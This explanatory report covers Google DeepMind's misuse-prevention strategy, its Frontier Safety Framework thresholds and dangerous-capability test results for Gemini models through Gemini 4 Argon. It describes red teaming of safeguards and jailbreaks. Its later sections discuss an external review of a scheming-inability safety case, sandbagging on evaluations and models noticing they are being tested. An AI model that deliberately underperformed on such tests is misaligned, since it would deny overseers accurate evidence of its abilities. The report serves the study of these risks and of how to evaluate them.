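# Google DeepMind's safeguards against AI misuse and the capability tests that trigger them

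## The misuse strategy Google DeepMind set out in April 2025

Google DeepMind is the Google artificial intelligence laboratory that develops the Gemini family of models. One danger it plans for is that someone will use such a model to do great damage, for example to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the laboratory's strategy for preventing this. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The part on misuse also applies to current models, and Google DeepMind puts it into practice through a set of published rules called the Frontier Safety Framework.

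Under the strategy, the developer first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could not, the developer does not need costly safeguards against that harm. If it could, the developer adds safeguards to keep bad actors from accessing the dangerous capability, then attacks those safeguards to see whether they hold. Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and say that many of the problems in it are still open.

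### Misuse and severe harm

Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from three other sources of harm. Misalignment means the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a harmful output whose consequences the system did not foresee. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. The researchers think ordinary safety engineering already handles mistakes fairly well, and that structural risks often require new norms or institutions that a single company cannot supply.

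The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment. It is misuse if a hacker asks a model to find a flaw in a power company's software and write an attack on it, and the model complies. It would be misalignment if the company's own programmers used the model in good faith and it knowingly inserted a flaw into their code so that it could later act without oversight. The damage may be the same in both cases, but the defenses differ, so an identity check that might stop the hacker would do nothing about the programmers' model. Some cases mix the two, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

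Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, but they leave the exact threshold open. A fatal crash of a self-driving car does not count, because fatal car crashes happen regularly anyway, while anything that would permanently destroy humanity clearly does. They leave the cases in between to society rather than Google DeepMind, to be judged by how much risk society will tolerate. This is reasonable in principle, but society has not given the company a threshold, and the company still has to make decisions about releases.

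Societies already prevent most deliberate harm on this scale by making it hard to carry out and by punishing those who try. A capable AI model could weaken both protections. It could give one person weapons expertise and something like a large workforce, so that a plot needs fewer accomplices. It might also help a plotter evade surveillance, but the same technology may help the police, and the researchers think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

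### Why the tests come before the safeguards

Shah and colleagues favor a strategy they call "observe and mitigate" for most risks of a new technology. A developer releases the technology in stages, watches for harm, and tightens the rules where harm appears. They favor this because the drawbacks of early restrictions often outweigh the benefits. They point to the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

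For severe harms, Google DeepMind rejects the strategy of waiting to observe harm before addressing it, because the first harm observed could itself be the catastrophe. It compares this problem to one in the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule that out by theoretical analysis because they could not run an experiment.

However, a developer who acts before the evidence is in may build safeguards that turn out to be unworkable, excessive or pointless. Even safeguards that work have drawbacks. Filters that screen every request cost money, slow replies and sometimes block innocent questions. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology can make the model useless to legitimate biologists. Some ways of encrypting a model's weights (its learned numbers) make it harder for engineers to find and fix faults in training.

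The test is a compromise between these two pressures. The developer waits for evidence that a model is capable of causing harm, rather than for harm to occur, and adds heightened safeguards when the risk justifies them. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that this point had not yet arrived, because early evidence suggested that existing frontier models did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm.

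If the evaluators miss a dangerous capability, the model is released without the safeguards that the strategy would have required. Nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a model could also become dangerous between two rounds. Shah and colleagues rely here on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption still allows for fast progress, and they find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, which would leave less time to react. Developers therefore build in a safety buffer, a test result that warns them some months, or some amount of computing, before a model is likely to become dangerous.

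### From threat model to red team

The strategy begins with threat modeling, in which researchers describe realistic ways that someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. They ask who the attacker is, what the attacker already has, what the model would add and how large the damage could be. In a report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind considers how much the model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks when used as part of a larger AI system.

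The researchers derive a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level at which access to the AI model would significantly improve an attacker's chances compared with existing tools. Evaluators then measure the model against this threshold with dangerous capability evaluations. These use proxy tasks because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a weapon. Evaluators should test a version of the model without safeguards that limit its abilities, since an attacker may find a way around those safeguards.

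If the model reaches the threshold, the developer turns to mitigations. Shah and colleagues describe six kinds:

- Refusal training, which they call harmlessness post-training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Capability suppression makes a model unable, and not merely unwilling, to help with a dangerous task.
- Monitoring detects attempts to reach a dangerous capability and triggers a response, such as ending the conversation or passing the user to a weaker model.
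- Access restrictions reserve a dangerous capability for vetted users with an approved purpose.
- Security for model weights keeps outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the model.
- Societal readiness means using AI to strengthen defenses in the wider world, for instance by quickly patching vulnerable software in critical infrastructure, so that an attacker with AI help still fails.

The researchers do not expect any one of these safeguards to be enough. For instance, they doubt that anyone can train a model to resist every jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse). They note that computer scientists have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image classifiers and have largely failed to fix it. So they propose layering the safeguards, hoping that if an attack defeats one, another will stop it. Protecting the weights is especially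 important because anyone who has them can often remove refusal training with a little further training, and can run the model on a private computer where the developer cannot monitor its use.

Red teaming, in which a group deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards, comes last. Shah and colleagues want the red team to work from the developer's written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The team picks an assumption the argument depends on, such as that a classifier will detect when a user is trying to learn how to formulate a biological weapon. It then looks for requests that get past the classifier. If it finds any, the developer has to decide whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. A real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can, so the testers should get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defenses or a filter with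 looser settings. It also helps if the testers did not build the safeguards, so that they don't share the builders' blind spots.

A dangerous capability evaluation can be seen as a kind of red teaming on a model that has no safeguards yet. In both exercises, people try to misuse the model without causing actual harm, and see how far they get.

### Two kinds of safety case

The results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Safety cases come from older industries, and Shah and colleagues take their definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard. They describe two kinds of safety case for misuse.

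An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do the harm. The evidence is the model's poor performance on the dangerous capability evaluations, and the model needs no heightened safeguards as long as the argument remains valid. Its weakness is that a low score may reflect the testers' lack of skill or effort. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. A motivated attacker might do the same, and it is still an open question how hard evaluators should try before they accept a low score.

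In a mitigation-based case, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but argues that attackers cannot get at the capability. The evidence comes from red teaming, which can show how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet convert this into an estimate of overall risk. They expect early safety cases to rely heavily on qualitative evidence. A developer that moves from an inability case to a mitigation-based one therefore replaces a fairly simple claim about the model with a more complicated one that also covers its safeguards and the people who will attack them.

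### How the Frontier Safety Framework applies the strategy

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, before the paper, and has revised it three times since, most recently as version 3.1 in April 2026. Shah and colleagues say the framework is where the misuse strategy is put into practice, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites section 5 of the paper, on misuse, for its list of possible safeguards.

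The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to such harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need. The misuse CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN and cyber levels refer to uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with having no generative AI.

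| Domain | Critical Capability Level for misuse | Tracked Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm at severe scale | The model gives the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
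| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | The model can change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings so systematically and substantially that it adds expected harm at severe scale | None |

All three levels depend on the phrase "severe scale", which the definitions do not quantify. Unlike the cyber level, the CBRN level specifies the kind of attacker who would benefit, which gives evaluators a specific type of user to consider. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation level, the newest of the three, with version 3.0 in September 2025. The company still describes it as exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has barely begun.

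The right-hand column of the table shows the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. A TCL marks a lower level of capability than a CCL, at which harm could be significant but not severe. A model that reaches a TCL must go through mitigation and an assessment of the remaining (residual) risk. A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case.

The safety buffer from the 2025 paper appears in the framework as the alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets this threshold somewhat below a CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, and repeats it for a later version whose capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company's experts assess how close it is to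 the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan does not have to include new safeguards, and if the experts find the model still far from the CCL and the risk acceptable, it may consist of adjusting the threshold. According to Google's model card, which ConductAtlas reproduces in part, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and Google continued to deploy mitigations in that domain.

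The practice is less strict than the principle. In the 2025 paper, the researchers write that they introduce mitigations only if they identify dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, Google DeepMind applies some safeguards throughout a model's life and, where it sees fit, before the model reaches any threshold. The thresholds determine when it must also show that the safeguards are good enough and have an internal governance body accept the remaining risk before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this order, with the assessments against the CCLs and the CBRN TCL before the tests of the misuse safeguards.

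Other developers take a similar approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this type, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and identifies capability thresholds that trigger new mitigations as a common element. Google's strategy depends on other developers also protecting their models because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an attacker can otherwise switch to a less secure system.

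Google DeepMind also assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models from centralized developers, who can put safeguards around those models. It accepts that this may stop being true. A dangerous capability might one day come from several components working together, each easy to reproduce. Safeguards on any one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them.

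## Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3: testing for dangerous capabilities

From March 2025 to February 2026, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each among its most capable models at the time. It tested all four against its CCLs for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. All four reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that none reached the CCL. On CBRN weapons, only Deep Think reached the alert threshold. Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had also reached the CCL, and released the model with extra safeguards.

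### Four types of test

Shah and colleagues describe four types of dangerous capability evaluation, and Google has drawn on all of them for Gemini.

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several answers to a question, for example about why a virology experiment failed. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat on every new model. Google shuffles the answer options and asks each question many times so that luck and option order don't distort the score. The assumption is that a model without the relevant knowledge is less likely to help anyone do harm. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges that this knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore somewhat reassuring, while a high score is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, since a good textbook contains much of the same information.

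In an open-ended test, the model answers in its own words and an expert grades the answer. Google's questions range from ones a layperson might ask to ones that take a PhD and years of experience to ask or answer. Graders check whether the answer is accurate and complete, and whether someone could act on it. They can notice, for example, that a protocol is correct but leaves out the step where amateurs usually fail. However, nobody tries to follow the answer, so the grader has to guess what a novice could do with it.

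In agent tasks, evaluators give the model software tools and a control program, together known as scaffolding, and ask it to do something an attacker would have to do. Most of Google's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. These tests give a clear result and can be fairly realistic, which is much harder to achieve in a test of growing a pathogen. But a model that cannot complete an attack alone may still save a human attacker a great deal of work. Google acknowledged that its older set of agent tasks could rule out fully automated attacks but not significant help to a person.

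A human uplift trial measures that help directly. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at a difficult task. Panoplia Laboratories ran such a trial with novices doing laboratory work for a biological threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and provided part of the funding. A trial in a real laboratory can detect the effect of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. But trials are slow. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it had only preliminary results from this one, and the participants had used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trials also have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and a volunteer may give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

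### Getting the model to do its best

A low score may reflect only weak testing, so evaluators rely on elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or more computation.

Evaluators remove the safeguards first because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still know how. Eliciting a model's full abilities also helps prevent a developer from releasing it without adequate protection because it looked harmless. Someone might later find a prompting technique that makes it dangerous when it is already in use.

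Tools and computation can change a model's score a lot. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of N attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the model's chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if p were 2 percent, the same model would have an 18 percent chance of solving the challenge with 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance with 100.

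Google allowed 10 to 30 attempts per challenge for its Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro models, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also had more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search and a tool for reading long files. Google admits that these differences rule out a strict comparison between models. It prefers to measure the newest model accurately, since older ones are further from the critical capability levels (CCLs).

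Counting a single success in 75 attempts is reasonable for hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again. It would be less reasonable for a biological protocol, where each attempt may take weeks and a novice may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because evaluators can always try another prompt, tool or round of training, and the score may go up again. They could put in more effort than any attacker is likely to, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of researchers' time. In practice the developer decides how much elicitation to do, and that decision can affect whether its own model crosses a threshold.

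### How a safety buffer works

If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular assessment will reach the CCL.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and that scores usually rise by 15 points between assessments. The developer therefore sets the alert at 65. If today's model scores 64, the next one should score about 79, just below the danger level. The developer starts preparing safeguards now if today's model scores 66, because the next one could reach 81.

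Now suppose progress speeds up to 25 points between assessments. A model that scores 64 still triggers no alert, but its successor reaches 89, well past the danger level, before the next assessment. The developer could lower the alert to 55, or test twice as often so that scores rise by only 12.5 points between assessments and the alert at 65 is enough again. Either fix requires noticing the faster progress first, and the assessment that would reveal it may come too late.

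Weak elicitation uses up the buffer in the same way. If it leads evaluators to underrate the model by 10 points, a reported score of 64 is really 74, and even the usual 15-point rise takes the next model to 89.

This is why Google has a second trigger for a full assessment, an exceptional jump in capability, whatever the schedule says.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its 9 May version, gives the model's test results. A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety testing.

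Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on CBRN weapons with three sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, and it scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on all three. Experts also graded its open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but not chemical weapons, which Google's outside testers covered. The experts found many answers more detailed and accurate than before, and some of them potentially usable. But the model did not consistently guide a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon, and Google judged it below the alert threshold.

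The cyber tests had two parts. The older autonomous offense suite consists of capture-the-flag challenges. The newer key skills benchmark covers four things an attacker has to do: find out about the target, write attack tools, use existing tools, and stay hidden. The easy challenges are at the level of a college student, the medium ones at that of a graduate student, and the hard ones at that of an experienced security professional. Google has published these counts of challenges solved:

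| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offense, easy | 75 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Test retired |
| Autonomous offense, medium | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Test retired |
| Autonomous offense, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Test retired |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| New end-to-end attacks | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | 0 of 13 |

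At the time, a model reached the CCL for cyber uplift if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not, because it failed most of the hard challenges, the ones Google considers representative of real attacks. The model did reach the alert threshold, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. When it revised the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and got about the same scores. It did not repeat the CBRN tests, since the March version had not reached the CBRN alert threshold.

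### The dispute over the late model card

Outsiders learned these results some time after the model's launch. On 9 April 2025, about two weeks after the launch, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not published a model card. They wrote that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under the White House commitments, companies were to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including their tests for dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report would follow.

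Google first published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In that version, Google mentioned evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework in a single line, without results, and promised to publish a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have a new policy of holding back results until a model was fully released.

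Other critics complained that Google was slow to report its results. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments when the company released so little information so late. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that Google had last published results from dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February.

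Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller technical report once the model family was generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June.

Google has a partial defense. In the April card, it listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests it ran before release. If this is accurate, Bankston's first explanation is wrong. In May, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. That confidence could, by the logic of the safety buffer, justify releasing the new model before its own tests were complete, though Google does not say this is what happened.

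The Seoul commitments allowed companies to withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, but this exception can hardly have applied to a summary that Google published within weeks. The results Google left out of the April card mattered because they showed that a model already in public use had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

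The complaint that the card was thin applies less to the May version. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, rated the detail on Google's cyber tests as high and on its CBRN tests as moderate. It counted eight pages on severe risks from Google, fewer than from Anthropic (36) or OpenAI (16) but more than from Meta (one) or xAI (none). Google devoted only half a page to testing by outsiders.

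### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. In a May 2025 blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google announced that it was taking extra time to evaluate the model's safety and get advice from experts. It published the results on 1 August 2025 in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Google ran the capability tests without the safeguards it added for release.

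Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on the multiple-choice questions. On the open-ended questions, experts found that its answers were more detailed but did not consistently get a user through every critical step. These findings were much the same as those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had stayed below the alert threshold.

Google says it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of a new exercise and the model's general capabilities. In the exercise, eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios, looking at everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but they estimated that the model gave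 substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

The decision therefore depended heavily on the opinions of 15 people. Their opinions are weaker evidence than a trial, but they address the question more directly than an exam score does. Google reported no such exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from a more capable model and how much from a more thorough test.

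Other evidence suggested that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Outside testers found that its answers varied and sometimes contained errors that only an expert would notice. Google also said that a real attack requires restricted materials and practical skills that a model cannot supply. But Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, so it treated the model as though it had. It added safeguards against harmful answers, began monitoring use for signs of CBRN misuse, and had red teams try to jailbreak the safeguarded model. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that decides on releases, reviewed a safety case based on these measures before the launch.

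In the cyberattack tests, Deep Think solved 17 of the 28 medium key skills challenges, up from 11, but the number of hard ones it solved did not increase. Google judged that it was still at the alert threshold and below the CCL.

Deep Think tested the safety buffer. In May, Google had written that, cyberattacks aside, it was confident that models developed before the next regular assessment were unlikely to reach a CCL. Less than three months later, it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached one. Deep Think differed so much from earlier models that Google ran the full tests, so the second trigger worked. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN level, which would mean that its forecast in May was right. But it gave this conclusion in one sentence of its report on Gemini 3 Pro, without the analysis behind it, so outsiders cannot check it.

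### Gemini 3 Pro

Google had changed the thresholds by the time it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The old CBRN level described a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, and the old cyber level used a factor of ten. Google replaced both criteria with the current wording about expected harm at severe scale. It says the new wording addresses real-world harm more directly than the old, which focused on capability in isolation.

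Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons under the new definitions, although Deep Think had reached the old one. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions, especially those about cloning DNA, and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Because both the model and the threshold changed, the two results are weak evidence of whether the risk went up or down.

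In the other tests, Gemini 3 Pro seemed mostly to save time. Experts who graded its open-ended answers found them generally accurate, but the answers added little to what was already on the web and were not detailed enough for the attackers in question. Google also had experts try to get dangerous help from the model for each stage of an attack and compare it with what they could find online. They found minimal uplift. Outside testers thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it was of little use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

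The cyber results changed more. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

Google compares this score with six out of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models, although it had reported four in the earlier model cards. Additional attempts may explain part of the difference, since Google had raised the number for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 100. It had also revised the model and some of the challenges.

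With 11 of its 12 challenges solved, the benchmark could no longer show how far a model was above the alert threshold. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. One may require a model to scout a network, exploit a weakness, map the machines inside and then break into another machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, which was the main reason Google concluded that the model was below the CCL.

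That is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because a model that completes four of five stages scores zero, as does one that completes none, but could be far more useful to a human attacker. Shah and colleagues recommend that evaluators score intermediate milestones for this kind of reason. Google called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more detail later.

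Google also tested for harmful manipulation, with 610 participants recruited online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments. In the adversarial version, the chatbot was instructed to persuade participants of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold. Signing a petition is a low-stakes proxy for the high-stakes behavior that the CCL covers.

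### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It ran the CBRN tests in Deep Think mode and again found the model below the alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model's information as "highly accurate and actionable", whereas Google had called Gemini 3 Pro's only "occasionally actionable". Google still found that the instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to help an attacker significantly.

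Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had reached that alert threshold. It found that the new model was more capable but still below the CCL. However, Google didn't publish how many challenges the model solved, so readers cannot tell whether it completed any of the end-to-end attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed. Google kept its safeguards in both domains.

Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think mode did not improve the model's performance on the cyber tests, and it did considerably worse once Google took the cost into account. The most expensive setting was therefore not the most dangerous in these tests.

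### What a failed test can prove

Three of these four releases relied on an inability argument for every misuse CCL, and the fourth, Deep Think, relied on one for cyberattacks. Google's researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in such arguments.

One difficulty is that the thresholds are abstract. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm by helping them build a biological weapon. Before anyone can test for this, they have to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count, which takes an enormous amount of threat modeling.

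Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked specialists what each phase had cost. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates give evaluators a way to connect test scores to an attacker's budget. Evaluators still have to decide how large a saving amounts to severe harm, and Google has published no figure for that. Google leaves a safety margin for this uncertainty by treating a model as having reached a CCL when it cannot rule that out, as it did with Deep Think.

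The other weakness is that proxy tasks don't measure real-world risk directly. Google calls the gap between model evaluations and real-world risk an open question in the CBRN field, and says it is investing in laboratory trials to narrow it. The end-to-end cyber challenges are meant to narrow the same gap for hacking.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is an independent review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument is about misalignment, but it has the same form as one about misuse: the model failed certain tests, so it lacks the dangerous ability.

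The reviewers asked whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to actual use. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked them in deployment. They doubt that behavioral tests alone can ever justify a decision with such high stakes.

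Part of the problem is that failure on a test is weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have had the wrong tools, or may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers object that Google DeepMind offered no proof that sandbagging was absent. Google did check Gemini 3 Pro for sandbagging and found no examples, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. However, it also found cases where the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an artificial environment.

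Barrett and colleagues also had to define severe harm themselves, because Google DeepMind had left the definition to society. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They argue that if society has not agreed on a definition, the developer has to say what scale of harm its argument covers, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether the argument succeeds. They add that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the whole field.

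They also want an inability case to include the conditions that would invalidate it, since developers are trying to build many of the abilities it depends on a model lacking. This applies to misuse too, because Google wants Gemini to be good at programming and biology, and progress in either can bring a model closer to a CCL. By October 2026, Google was releasing Gemini 4 Argon, a model that may have reached critical levels.

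## Gemini 4 Argon: releasing a model that may have reached critical levels

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 13 October 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) had already reported a first release to selected cyber defenders. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as one for users' hardest problems. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL for cyberattacks or, because of its abilities in biology, the CCL for CBRN weapons.

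For most earlier models, Google had argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm, but Argon might well have had the abilities to do so, and Google had to argue instead that its safeguards would keep attackers from using them.

### What the capability tests found

In November 2025, Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro on cyberattacks mainly because the model completed none of 13 simulated end-to-end attacks. Google reports that Argon completed all 12 attacks in its test, and that the previous generation completed five. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon are only loosely comparable because the number of challenges changed, but Google can't use the same argument to clear Argon.

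A model can get a perfect score on 12 tasks and still fail at some similar attacks. If the tasks were a random sample of such attacks, a model that succeeds at 78 percent of them would complete all 12 about one time in 20. A perfect score also can't be improved on, so Google will need harder simulations to measure the next model, as it did when Gemini 3 Pro came close to the maximum score on the key skills benchmark.

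These results alone don't establish whether the model has reached the CCL, which Google defines by expected harm. That depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups a year attempt a major attack and a model raises their chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, it adds one successful attack a year. If the model also draws in another 100 groups, it adds three. Evaluators can't use a simulation to estimate how many groups will try. It provides some evidence about their chance of success, though a real target may have a security team watching the network.

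Google's red teaming of Gemini 4 Argon found measurable gains in biology, whereas experts who did similar work on Gemini 3 Pro had found minimal uplift over what was already online. But it is hard to estimate how much harm a gain in ability would cause. Google DeepMind built its biological and other CBRN scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment, and called the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. With such uncertain estimates, a model can improve enough that it may have crossed the threshold without anyone being able to show that it has.

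"Cannot rule out" therefore describes the evidence, and it can apply to a model slightly below the CCL or to one far above it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a subsection on whether the model noticed that it was in a CBRN evaluation and deliberately did badly. Such behavior could undermine an inability case, which depends on low scores. It matters less when the developer treats the CCL as reached, and so already assumes that the model has the dangerous ability.

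### Whether Google had found this before

In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think although it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. It later concluded that the model had not. Argon appears to be the first model Google has released that may have reached the CCL for cyberattacks.

| Model | Date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
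|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CCL not ruled out at release | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | No TCL or CCL reached | No CCL reached |
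| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out |

Google changed the definitions in September 2025, so the first two rows use older thresholds than the rest. The result for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, in which the company also judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities. Google did not assess Gemini 3 Flash separately either. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because the Flash model was less capable.

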